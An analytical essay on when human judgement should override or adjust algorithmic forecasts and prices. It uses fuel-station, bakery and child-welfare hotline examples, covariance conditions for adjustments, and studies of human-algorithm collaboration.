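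Chen and colleagues' analyst ignores the line and sets the guardrail at the tested prices just below and just above the best one. The best tested price here is 2, so the guardrail runs from 1 to 3. Lowering the price from 4.63 to 3 to stay within it raises profit from 3.5 to 10.0.

The theorem requires profit to have a single peak. With enough observations at each price, the optimal price then lies between those neighbours, so clipping cannot lower profit. The algorithm uses the data more efficiently because it fits its line to all the observations. The analyst compares a separate average for each price, and these averages are hard to tell apart when the prices are close together. If the number of price steps doubles, the analyst needs about 16 times as many observations at each price to keep the same exponent in the paper's bound on the analyst's error.

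The guardrail has a weakness that the theorem doesn't cover. When the guardrail changes the software's price, it uses one of the two test prices on either side of the best tested price, which the analyst has already found did no better. If the averages are accurate, the shop would earn at least as much by charging the best tested price.

| Method | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to all 11 prices | 4.63 | 3.5 |
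| The same, clipped to the guardrail | 3 | 10.0 |
| Best tested price | 2 | 13.5 |
| Straight line fitted only to prices 1, 2 and 3 | 2.08 | 13.5 |

The example favours using the best tested price, because that price happens to be exactly optimal. If the shop had tested only 1, 6 and 11, the best tested price would be 6, with a profit of 1.2. The software would recommend about 5.2, which would earn 2.4, and the guardrail of 1 to 11 would not change that price. A better rule than clipping is to use the software's price if it falls between the tested prices just below and just above the best one, and otherwise to use the best tested price. With accurate averages, this rule never earns less than the guardrail, and it needs no extra information.

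Using the wrong demand curve doesn't always reduce profit much. The paper's illustration uses demand of 10·exp(−p/3), a unit cost of 1 and test prices from 1 to 10. The software recommends a price of about 5.05 when the best price is 4, which loses only about 5 per cent of the possible profit. The analyst's guardrail of 4 to 6 has no effect because the recommended price already falls within it.

Chen and colleagues give formulas for when the software's price is sure to fall outside the guardrail. One covers isoelastic demand, b/pᵃ, where a 1 per cent rise in price always reduces demand by about a per cent. If c is the unit cost and the test divides the range into n steps, the highest tested price must exceed

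c · (a/(a − 1) − 1/2 − 2/n) / (1/3 − 2/n).

For a = 2 and n = 10, the paper prints a threshold of 2.25c, but its formula gives 9.75c. If the highest tested price is 3c, which is above the first figure but below the second, the software recommends about 1.97c, although the best price is 2c. The guardrail runs from 1.8c to 2.2c, so it leaves that recommendation unchanged. With this kind of demand, the guarantee therefore applies only to shops that have tried prices almost ten times their cost.

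One way to repair the software is to let it fit a more flexible curve. Chen and colleagues accept that joining the observed points with straight segments might fit better than a single line. But as the last row of the table shows, the shop can do very well with a straight line if it fits the line only to prices near the best one, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

The same idea works when the software keeps learning. Suppose it tests prices just above and below its current price, fits a line to the results and moves to the price the line recommends. In the exponential example, each round halves the distance to the optimal price, taking the price from 4.63 to 3.32, then 2.66, then 2.33. After two rounds, profit is 11.6, already higher than with the guardrail. *Learning Underspecified Models* studies a similar seller, a monopolist who assumes a straight line to save memory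 and updates it after each observation.

The monopolist in *Learning Underspecified Models* (2022) models demand as a straight line, but true demand is typically curved, so the model is wrong from the start. *Dynamic Pricing with Adversarially-Censored Demands* (2025) also uses a straight-line model, partly because earlier work found that such a model can still lead the seller to the optimal price when demand has another form. This requires the seller to keep experimenting near its current price, which a retailer limited to a few promotions may not be able to do.

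This kind of refitting does not correct every mistake in the model. In one simulation in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025), demand depends on the square of an input, but the seller's model uses the input itself. The seller loses more revenue than with the right model, and it loses still more in a second simulation, where the mismatch is worse. Moving the price closer to the best average price cannot correct an error that changes with the circumstances of each sale.

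### Wrong records of past outcomes

Software can also use the right inputs and the right kind of model but learn from incorrect records. Somebody may type in the wrong sales figure, or a firm may fill gaps in its sales history with poor guesses. Chen and colleagues show that if the errors are unrelated to the inputs and have a nonzero average, least squares adds that average to every prediction.

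If a tenth of the records are 50 units too high, every prediction ends up 5 units too high, and the squared error stays at 25 however many records the firm collects. Chen and colleagues prove that a cap cannot increase the loss in any case if it is no more than 5 units below the highest true value. More severe contamination makes this condition easier to meet, because even a poor cap can more easily improve on a worse algorithm.

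Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a large gain. If true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a cap at 100 reduces the average loss only from 25 to about 24.2. That cap changes a prediction only when the true value is above 95, and leaves an error of 5 everywhere else. The best single cap, 95, reduces the loss only to 23.3. If true values ran only from 90 to 100, a cap at 95 would reduce it to 8.3. A fixed cap is useful against this kind of error when the error is large compared with the normal range of outcomes.

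When the direction of the error is unknown, the theorem also allows a floor up to 5 units above the lowest true value. With true values from 0 to 100, the permitted range could be 5 to 95. If the software's predictions are all 5 too high, they never fall below 5, so the floor is unnecessary but harmless.

Statisticians would normally suggest a robust method, one that a minority of bad records cannot distort much. Chen and colleagues leave out robust methods because these usually require some knowledge of the contamination, such as whether there is any. That is too dismissive, because median regression, which minimises the total absolute error instead of the total squared error, can be used without knowing which records are wrong. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, median regression would reduce the lasting error in this example from 5 units to about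 1.4, and the squared error from 25 to about 2, which is far lower than any fixed cap achieves.

Robust methods have drawbacks. If a shop's sales are modest on most days and very high on a few, the median is below the average even when every record is correct, so a forecast of the median will understate average demand. Robust methods also do not help when most records are wrong in the same way. The fuel station's faulty meter misses 3 units every day, so the median is 3 units too low.

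### Wrong inputs

Random error in an input makes the input appear to matter less than it does, however much data there is. Suppose demand changes by 2 units for every unit of consumer confidence, which is measured by a survey. True confidence has a variance of 16, and the survey adds random error with a variance of 4. Even with unlimited data, least squares gives a slope of 2 × 16/(16 + 4) = 1.6 instead of 2.

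Correcting the slope from 1.6 to its true value of 2 may be a mistake. If future surveys contain the same kind of error, the slope of 1.6 gives an average squared error of 12.8, while the true slope gives 16 because it magnifies the survey error more. The smaller slope is a problem only when the quality of the input changes. With perfectly measured inputs, the true slope would predict expected demand exactly, while the slope of 1.6 would leave an average squared error of about 2.6.

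Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem on guardrails for cases where the new input is wrong, but its assumptions, as written, contradict each other. One requires that input errors not distort the software's learned slopes, which is possible only if those errors never affect the prediction, while another requires that they sometimes do. The proof still works for software that learned from accurate inputs and later receives wrong ones.

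Suppose such errors make a prediction 10 units too high a fifth of the time and 10 units too low another fifth, whatever the true value is. If true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average loss is 40. Limiting predictions to the range 0 to 100 reduces the loss to 37.3, and limiting them to 5 to 95, the tightest range the theorem allows, reduces it to 36. As with wrong records, a fixed range does little to improve predictions in the middle.

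### A technical fault at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child-welfare hotline. The tool ran with wrong live inputs for many months, and researchers later examined what the staff had done. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the referral (send it for investigation). The tool uses county records to predict, for each child, the chance of removal from the home and the chance of another referral. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest of these predictions. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the referral out.

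Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated scores from incomplete histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated afterwards. They studied 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 and 12,680 from the 19 months before the tool arrived. They excluded cases in which workers had no choice, such as those the county must investigate by law.

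The displayed score was correct for only 22 per cent of referrals. It was too low for 53 per cent and too high for 24 per cent, usually by a small amount. The effect on the flags was more serious. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have been flagged, 1,958 were not. Another 41 were flagged by mistake.

Workers did not simply follow the scores. They screened in about the same share of the referrals that should have been flagged, whether or not the flag appeared. Among referrals with the same recalculated score, the odds of being screened in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Those referrals also turned out to be more serious. Once they were screened in, the odds that the family received services or the county reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high.

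An earlier version of the study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), compares referrals for which workers saw similar scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of the referrals whose score should have been higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. Among the referrals they screened in, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

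The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker. In the earlier study, workers screened in 57 per cent of wrongly flagged referrals, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged ones, so they seem to have spotted some of the mistakes. In the later study's regressions, a mistaken flag still seemed to make workers more likely to order an investigation, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

The fault mainly affected families with a history in the county's records, because a false zero makes no difference to a family whose true count is zero. The calls about them may also have been more alarming. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other data, and they warn that workers may have treated these referrals differently because the underlying risk was different. The study is good evidence that workers did not follow the scores blindly, but weaker evidence of how many errors they corrected,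 especially since nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the referrals they screened out.

The tool still influenced decisions, although workers seem not to have relied on its scores completely. After it came into use, workers screened in 77 per cent of the referrals that deserved a flag, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of the rest, down from 61 per cent. Among the referrals they screened in, the share leading to services rose from 14 to 17 per cent, and the share connected to an earlier case rose from 11 to 16 per cent.

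Chen and colleagues cite the study to support human safeguards, but the workers were not applying a guardrail. In the theory, bad data do little harm to the analyst's limit because the analyst bases it on rough experience rather than a large data set. The hotline workers, by contrast, had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct histories. Many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues do not know whether workers trained after the tool was introduced would have done as well.

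### What the buyer of closed software can change

Once the county knew about the false zeros, it sensibly corrected the queries. The workers' judgement was most valuable before then, because the county couldn't fix a fault nobody had found, but a worker could notice that a score didn't fit a family's file without knowing anything about database queries.

Chen and colleagues have another answer to the repair objection. Many firms buy their software, and a station manager cannot see how it works, let alone redesign it. Only the vendor can add the rival's price to the model, replace least squares with median regression or change the form of the demand curve. But the buyer still controls the records it supplies and the prices it charges, so if the software learns from new data, the buyer can correct bad sales figures, choose some prices at random and stop testing prices at which nobody buys.

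The buyer can also correct the output. Suppose the predictions are all 5 units too high, and the firm compares 25 of them with carefully measured outcomes. If outcomes vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 10, the average difference will estimate the error to within about 2 units. Subtracting that average from future predictions would reduce the expected squared error from 25 to about 4, compared with 23.3 under the best fixed cap. The firm must measure these outcomes separately, because its ordinary records are also 5 units too high on average and would make the predictions look correct.

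A firm that repairs its software should also review its old limits. Suppose the vendor adds the rival's price to the fuel station's software, which then charges the best reply to that price. If the manager keeps matching the rival's price out of habit, revenue falls from 2,113 to 2,100 when the rival charges 30, and from 1,800 to 1,600 when the rival charges 20.

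## Private information: what the person knows and the algorithm does not

An employee who knows something that the software's inputs leave out may be able to improve its forecast, even when the software has accurate records, the right demand curve and unlimited data.

The standard example is the broken leg, which the American psychologist Paul Meehl introduced in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and retold in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* In the later version, a sociologist uses a formula based on a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict a 90 per cent chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, no sensible sociologist would stick with the formula.

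The formula is sound, since nine in ten professors with that profile do go to the cinema. It has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and nobody in the sociologist's sample of several hundred people had one. The doctor doesn't need a sample to know that a broken leg rules out a trip to the cinema, as it does most things that involve moving about.

Meehl's book also quotes a more sweeping objection to formulas, from the psychologist Gordon Allport. If 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport argued, it doesn't follow that this delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because every person is different. That is true, but a forecaster who knows only about the broken home still can't do better than 80 per cent. Also knowing that the delinquent has just found a steady job might improve the forecast.

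Meehl thought that such cases seldom justify ignoring a formula. His 1957 article allows it when the facts are as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl added that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. According to the 1996 preface to Meehl's book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, clinicians were more accurate than formulas in no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies comparing the two. Those studies mostly tested clinicians against formulas, however, and a person who is less accurate than a formula overall might still occasionally know a fact, such as a broken leg, that the formula lacks.

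### How much an adjustment has to get right

Let ε be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and let η be the amount that the manager adds to the forecast. After the adjustment the error is ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The adjustment lowers the variance only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

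The covariance is negative when the manager tends to add to forecasts that are too low and subtract from forecasts that are too high. But changing the forecast also adds variance, and the benefit has to outweigh it. Dividing both sides by var(η) shows that, on average, each unit of adjustment must go with more than half a unit of needed correction. A manager who adds 30 when the forecast is 16 too low leaves it 14 too high, a slight improvement. If the forecast is only 14 too low, adding 30 makes it worse.

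Private information can worsen a forecast even when it is true and relevant, because the manager may overreact to it or make unrelated changes to the forecast along with it.

If the software is already optimal for its inputs, its error averages zero for every combination of them. An adjustment based on those same inputs then has no covariance with the error and can only add variance, so studying the sales charts for longer won't help the manager unless the software uses them poorly. If the manager has outside information and sizes every adjustment perfectly, the covariance equals −var(η) and the expected squared error falls by var(η). In the earlier coin example, learning the first toss moves the forecast up or down by 25 percentage points. The variance of that movement is 0.0625, which equals the reduction in the average squared error.

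In *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele derive the covariance condition and apply it to merchants at an American car-parts retailer. Letting the merchants change the forecasts used to order stock raised profits by 4.92 per cent on average, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

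| Part of the change in forecast variance | Value |
|---|---|
| Variance added by the adjustments, var(η) | 2,361.16 |
| Covariance with the software's error, cov(ε, η) | −2,064.82 |
| Net change, var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η) | −1,768.48 |

The covariance was well below the required threshold of about −1,181. Each unit of adjustment corresponded to about 0.87 units of needed correction, so the merchants overreacted only a little. Shrinking all their adjustments by an eighth would have lowered the variance by only another 37.

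These figures don't prove that the merchants had private information. Kesavan and colleagues point out that managers can also improve accuracy by correcting a bias they have noticed in past forecasts. That played almost no part here, since the average adjustment was just 0.32 units. But a merchant could produce a negative covariance by noticing that the software overreacts to last month's sales, which anyone with the same sales record could see. The test in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* is better at distinguishing private information from a better reading of shared data, because it compares an expert's predictions only within groups of cases that look alike to the models.

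The benefit of merchants' changes also depended on the length of the sales record. For 521 products whose sales were still growing, the average squared error, scaled for the number of stores, was 5.98 with automatic forecasts and 2.35 when merchants could change them. For the roughly 17,000 established products, it was 2.26 and 2.25 respectively. Some of the gain on growing products may therefore come from a shortage of data, and that part would shrink as sales accumulated.

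The near-tie for established products may combine two opposite effects. The merchants' changes seemed to lower the error by 0.55 for products with high margins and raise it by 0.53 for those with low margins. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, but the gap between them probably isn't due to chance. Merchants may take more care over the products that earn the most.

### A local event on one day in twenty

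Return to the fuel station and suppose that demand is 100 on an ordinary day and 140 when there is an event nearby, such as a football match. Events fall on 5 per cent of days, and the software has no record of them. Leaving aside other daily variation, the best it can do with unlimited data is to forecast the overall average, 102, every day. It is then 2 too high on ordinary days and 38 too low on event days, so its mean squared error is

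0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 38² = 76.

The manager has seen the posters and adds 30 on event days. The forecast of 132 is still 8 too low, but the mean squared error falls to

0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 8² = 7.

Suppose the manager also makes changes on ordinary days, out of habit or to feel useful. These changes average zero, have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated to demand. They add 0.95 × 10² = 95 to the mean squared error, which rises to 102. The station would do better with the software alone, even though the manager knows as much about events as before.

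The random changes leave the covariance at −57 but raise var(η) from about 43 to about 138, which moves the threshold that the covariance must fall below from about −21 to about −69. Random changes of about 8.5 units would have been enough to cancel the whole benefit of the manager's knowledge of events. That is small next to the 30 units added for an event, but there are 19 ordinary days for every event day.

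Meehl's worry about imaginary broken legs concerns a different mistake, seeing an event where there is none. The manager might leave most ordinary days alone but sometimes mistake one for an event day and add 30. Spotting a real event lowers that day's squared error by 38² − 8² = 1,380, while a false alarm raises it by 32² − 2² = 1,020. The manager's changes therefore increase the total squared error if there are more than about 1.35 false alarms for each real event spotted, or equivalently if fewer than about 43 per cent of the alarms are right. A manager who spots every event but also mistakes just over 7 per cent of ordinary days for event days does no better than the software.

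The manager should make a smaller adjustment when the alarms are less reliable. If only half of them are right, expected demand after an alarm is 120, so the manager should add 18 to the forecast. This would give an average squared error of 400 on those days. Adding 30 would give 544, which is still better than the 724 from leaving the forecast alone.

### Averaging the model and the manager

A firm that can't tell good adjustments from bad ones can average the manager's forecast with the model's. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) proposed this in a study of five business forecasting situations. The study first isolated the managers' intuition, the part of their forecasts that the model's inputs could not explain, and then tested combinations of manager and model.

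In all five situations, the combination beat both the model and the manager. On average, its R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, was 0.09 (16 per cent) higher than that of the better of the two. The comparison used cross-validation, which tests a forecast on cases not used to fit it. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule that needs no estimation, "50% model + 50% manager".

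Equal weighting is equivalent to halving every adjustment. This quarters the variance that the adjustments add but only halves their covariance with the software's error, so for the adjustments to help, each unit need only correspond to a quarter of a unit of needed correction. At the fuel station, equal weighting makes a harmful set of adjustments useful.

| What the station does with the manager's adjustments | Mean squared error |
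|---|---|
| Ignores them all | 76 |
| Accepts them all | 102 |
| Halves them all | 54 |
| Accepts only increases of more than 20 | 21.5 |
| Accepts only those made for real events | 7 |

The fourth row assumes that the random changes follow a bell curve, so few are larger than 20. Halving the manager's changes is close to the best any single fixed weight can do, since the ideal weight of 0.41 gives 52.8. But it also loses half of the increase on event days, when the manager is right. The station gains much more by treating the manager's large changes differently from the small ones.

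Blattberg and Hoch used simple database models, and their figures imply that the better single forecast explained only a little over half of the variation. With better software, there is less to gain from adding a manager's forecast. If the two forecasts' errors are unrelated and average zero, weighting them equally beats the software alone only when the manager's mean squared error is less than three times the software's. As data accumulate, the manager's error would soon exceed that limit unless the software lacked some relevant information. Brau and colleagues' algorithm learns how much weight to give planners, so the share doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

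### Asking for the adjustment instead of a forecast

Managers who forecast from scratch have to repeat the software's work, and do it worse, before adding what only they know. A hospital could ask a surgeon how many minutes to add to the software's estimate because of things the software has no data on, rather than how long the operation will take.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares asking a person for a direct forecast with asking for a private information adjustment. In both cases the firm feeds the answer into an algorithm, which weights it, so even a person whose forecasts are worse than the algorithm's can improve the result.

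The second question has an advantage because people are inconsistent. Let P be the effect of the private information, v the person's random error in judging it, and u the random error in judging the public information, which the algorithm also has. A direct forecast contains P + v + u in addition to what the algorithm could predict from the public information, whereas the adjustment contains only P + v. If the person were perfectly consistent, u and v would be zero and both questions would reveal P.

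At the fuel station, P is the effect of events and has a variance of 76. Suppose the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 2 when judging P but 10 when forecasting ordinary demand. If the manager gives a direct forecast, the firm subtracts its own forecast and multiplies the difference by the best constant weight. An adjustment needs no subtraction, so the firm just multiplies it by the best constant weight.

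| Manager's error in judging events | Mean squared error with direct forecasts | With adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 55.1 | 43.2 |

The better question helps much less in the second row, because the manager is now nearly as unreliable about events as about everything else. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that, in general, the better question's advantage grows with the error in handling public information and shrinks with the error in handling private information. Controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

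To answer the second question well, people need to know what the algorithm already uses, so that they don't count the same information twice. In Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), people predicted demand for products while able to see an algorithm's predictions. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25 per cent. In another experiment, prompting people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information cut their error by 34 per cent.

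### Turning a forecast into an order

Even with a good forecast of demand, a bakery must still decide how much to bake. Suppose a loaf costs €1 to make and sells for €5, and the bakery throws away unsold bread. Running one loaf short loses €4 of profit, while baking one too many loses €1. The bakery should therefore bake more than average demand, enough to meet demand on 4 days in 5. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and people tend to solve it badly.

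Giving people better information doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. The National Science Foundation's summary of a grant for Blair Flicker's doctoral research describes laboratory subjects who received a noisy signal about future demand. The signal should have let them earn more than they could have by placing the best order without it, but they lost this advantage through poor calculations. The project therefore proposed having people forecast demand and software choose the order.

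*Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* (Flicker, 2025) describes a method called FIND for turning a manager's single-number demand forecast into an order. The software compares the manager's past forecasts with what customers then bought, and estimates how likely each level of demand is after a forecast like today's. It then places the best order for that distribution.

Suppose the bakery manager forecasts 150 loaves. After similar forecasts in the past, demand averaged 130, with a standard deviation of 15 and a bell-shaped spread. The software should order about 143, which corrects for the manager's optimism and adds a margin for the high cost of running short. If the manager's forecasts were less reliable, with the same average demand but a standard deviation of 30, the software should order about 155.

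Flicker reports eight experiments in which FIND did better than every other way of ordering, including people's own orders and an algorithm's, across a broad range of conditions. In the last four experiments, people received the private information as images, colours and tones instead of numbers, to imitate the vague signals that managers pick up at work. FIND did as well with these as with numbers.

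The benefit may come from better calculation, since an adjusted order can in principle contain everything that a revised forecast does. Using an earlier model, Rekik and colleagues (2017) show that a correct adjustment to the software's order is mathematically equivalent to updating the distribution of demand and working out a new order. In their simulations, adjustments were beneficial even though the manager's signal could be wrong and the manager might or might not trust it.

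FIND needs a record of the manager's past forecasts, so it is of little use with a new manager. The record also has to stay representative. A baker who discovers that the software trims every forecast by 20 loaves may start adding 20 back, and the software will take a while to adjust. Averaging and asking for adjustments are easier to start using, though an algorithm that learns how much weight to give the manager's answers also needs a record of past answers.

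### Could the software have the information instead?

Once events are known to matter, the fuel station can buy an events calendar. Three years of records contain about 55 event days, enough for the software to learn roughly how much an event adds. In principle, anything a person can put into words can become an input, so on this view the manager's advantage lasts only until somebody sets up the data feed.

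Rare facts are harder to deal with this way. Adding a column for broken legs doesn't improve a formula until the sample includes some people with broken legs. One kind of rare fact may hardly matter, but a business can encounter many kinds. Periop Leader (2026), a newsletter for managers of operating theatres, reports a study on predicting how long operations take. Hospitals should expect little or no past data on the specific procedure for about 44 per cent of their cases, and for about 84 per cent of the distinct combinations of procedures.

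The data on a particular surgeon are even more limited. *Development and evaluation of an operative case length prediction model* (2026) uses 55,495 operations by 299 surgeons, an average of about 186 each across all types of operation. A hospital can therefore have abundant data overall but almost none on a particular surgeon performing a particular operation. The study reported by Periop Leader recommends Bayesian methods, which start from a prior expectation and revise it as cases come in. These can make better use of a few cases, but somebody still has to supply a sensible prior expectation.

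Systems that read text weaken this defence of human judgement considerably. Meehl's doctor could manage without a sample by using general knowledge about legs and cinemas, which a large language model also has. Given a note about the professor's accident, the model can predict a night at home even if the sociologist's data contain no similar case. Researchers are building forecasting tools on this principle, including the AI agent in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) describes other work from the same year that trains a language model to pick out facts from a supervisor's context that complement an existing recommendation.

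Flicker's pictures and tones stood for impressions that a manager can't easily turn into numbers, but software can now process both if somebody installs a camera or a microphone. A person and an algorithm can still get different information from the same picture. In an X-ray classification task in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, human judgement could improve the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30 per cent of patients, though better models may have reduced that share since the 2024 result.

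Firms can also build general human knowledge into the software. Columbia Business School describes DeepStock, an inventory system at Tmall, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its designers found that the AI worked best when it followed the basic logic that experienced inventory managers use. That logic covers knowledge that stays the same from day to day, such as the need to hold more stock when deliveries are slow. The system still lacks new information, such as a supplier's phone call this morning to say that the lorry has broken down.

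Using the available information well is also different from having more of it. According to Georgia Tech, research behind a December 2025 article on autonomous supply chains found that language models with good prompts, data-sharing rules and guardrails can outperform people at managing a supply chain. A firm might reasonably conclude that its planners should stop placing orders, but it would still want to hear about things missing from the models' data, such as the news about the lorry.

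The information that remains private is mostly unrecorded, such as a phone call, posters on the way to work or a customer's remark about moving away. If the software can use such facts when an employee types them in an ordinary sentence, the employee no longer needs the right to change its number. The objection is therefore a good argument against overrides in those cases, but the employee still has to notice the fact and report it. Some facts will go unreported because the employee is busy, has promised to keep them confidential or doesn't realise that they matter.

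The covariance condition applies to any adjustment, whether a person or a machine makes it. An AI agent that scans the local news for the fuel station may find more real events than the manager does. But if it also adds 30 units for every school concert, it will do more harm than good once it raises more than about 1.35 false alarms for each real event. The firm can at least test the agent on several years of old news before using it, which it can't do with the manager.

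Information can also go from the algorithm to the person, who then makes the decision. Guo and Spiess study an algorithm that picks out a few facts about each case but makes no recommendation. A person combines those facts with whatever else they know. Guo and Spiess tested this on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, using simulated decision-makers who saw up to ten facts about each home. Choosing the facts separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts, because some facts mislead more than they help. The simulated decision-makers had no private information, however, so the test doesn't show how well real people would combine the selected facts with what they already know.

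## Knowing when to override

The fuel station's manager spotted every football match, but also made random changes on ordinary days, which cancelled out the benefit. The manager lacked selectivity, which means changing the software's number a lot when there is good reason to think it is far off, and hardly at all otherwise. The covariance condition measures whether a person's changes were selective enough, but it doesn't explain why people find being selective difficult.

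Trust is how closely a person follows the software on average, while selectivity is how far they limit their changes to particular forecasts. Suppose one manager moves each of 20 forecasts by 2 units, while another leaves 19 alone and adds 40 units to the twentieth because of a sports match. Both move the forecasts by an average of 2 units, so they trust the software equally, but only the second manager is likely to improve the forecasts.

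General distrust can come from a label alone. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a study in which managers reacted more strongly to errors from a system called AI than to errors from a traditional model, even when the two performed identically. According to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), people often ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice. Persuading them to trust the software more would reduce the first mistake but make the second more common.

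### The same weight in every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call one failure of selectivity "naive advice weighting". If h is the person's own prediction and a is the algorithm's, the person's final prediction is

F = wh + (1 − w)a,

with roughly the same weight w in every case. The person therefore moves the algorithm's number by w(h − a), which is a bigger change when the two predictions are further apart. The trouble is that they can be far apart for different reasons. The person may have private information, or may simply have made a poor guess from information that the algorithm uses better. A constant weight treats both in the same way.

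In the fuel station example, demand is 100 on ordinary days and 140 on the 5 per cent of days with an event, and the software always forecasts 102. Suppose the manager's forecasts are right on average on both kinds of day but have a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the manager averages the two forecasts, a forecast of 140 on an event day becomes 121, which is 19 too low. A forecast of 90 on an ordinary day becomes 96, which is 4 too low, while the software's 102 is only 2 too high.

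Over many days, the software alone has a mean squared error of 76 and the manager alone has one of 100. Weighting them equally gives 44, and the best constant weight gives 43. If the manager used the software's forecast on ordinary days and their own on event days, the error would be 8.8. Even the best constant weight therefore beats the software but misses most of the benefit of the manager's knowledge.

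In the first experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. Balakrishnan, in *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, suggests that people normally treat advisers this way, giving similar weight to every suggestion from someone they trust. This works badly when the adviser is excellent on some cases and hopeless on others.

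In the second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut error by 25 per cent. Participants didn't need to know how it combined those inputs. With a list of inputs, the manager can check whether football matches are included, which is easier than judging whether the software is any good. The list also helps the manager decide how much to change the forecast and in which direction. If matches are missing, the forecast for a match day is probably too low, by about as much as a match usually adds.

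Balakrishnan reports that in the third experiment, prompting people to change the algorithm's prediction only because of private information cut the error by a further 21 per cent compared with listing the algorithm's inputs alone. Evidently, people who knew what the algorithm lacked had still been adjusting its prediction based on their own view of the information it already had.

Professional training doesn't remove the difficulty of knowing when to override an algorithm. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's circumstances did. According to an abstract of the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), this was because radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight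 relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two.

A second opinion adds less when it rests on the same evidence as the first. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI each then put the probability at 75 per cent. The combined probability would be 90 per cent if they relied on separate evidence, but still 75 per cent if both were reacting to the same shadow.

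People may be swayed by an AI's predictions even when it states that it is uncertain and they would do better to ignore it. Moehring told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that people became more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain.

### Cases unlike the training data

A person may also need to override the software when a case is unlike the ones the software learned from. This can happen even with abundant data, because few of the records may resemble the case at hand. If a shop describes each sale by 20 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million possible combinations, and a record of 10,000 sales covers less than 1 per cent of them.

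Software fills these gaps by assuming that the pattern it found elsewhere continues. Suppose the fuel station has 10,000 days of sales at prices averaging $5.00, with a standard deviation of $0.25, and fits a straight demand line to them. If daily sales vary around the line with variance σ², the variance of estimated demand at a price z standard deviations from the average is

(σ²/n)(1 + z²).

With σ = 20, this is 0.04 at a price of $5.00. At $7.50, 10 standard deviations away, it is about 4, the same as the station would get at an average price with only 100 days of data. That is still quite precise, but the formula assumes that the line stays straight up to $7.50. If customers start taking the bus at $6.00, the forecast may be far off, and none of the 10,000 records will show it.

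People should adjust an algorithm's predictions more for outliers, cases that don't resemble its training data, than for inliers, which do. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) found that people don't distinguish enough between the two. Participants who saw a mixture ended up 143 to 176 per cent further from the optimal prediction than participants who saw only one kind.

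The comparison shows that the difficulty was having to switch between usual cases and outliers, since people who faced only outliers did much better. Suppose the software's forecasts need 2 units added in usual cases and 20 in unusual ones. Someone who sees only one kind of case may settle on about the right correction, but someone who sees both and adds 11 to every forecast will always be off by 9.

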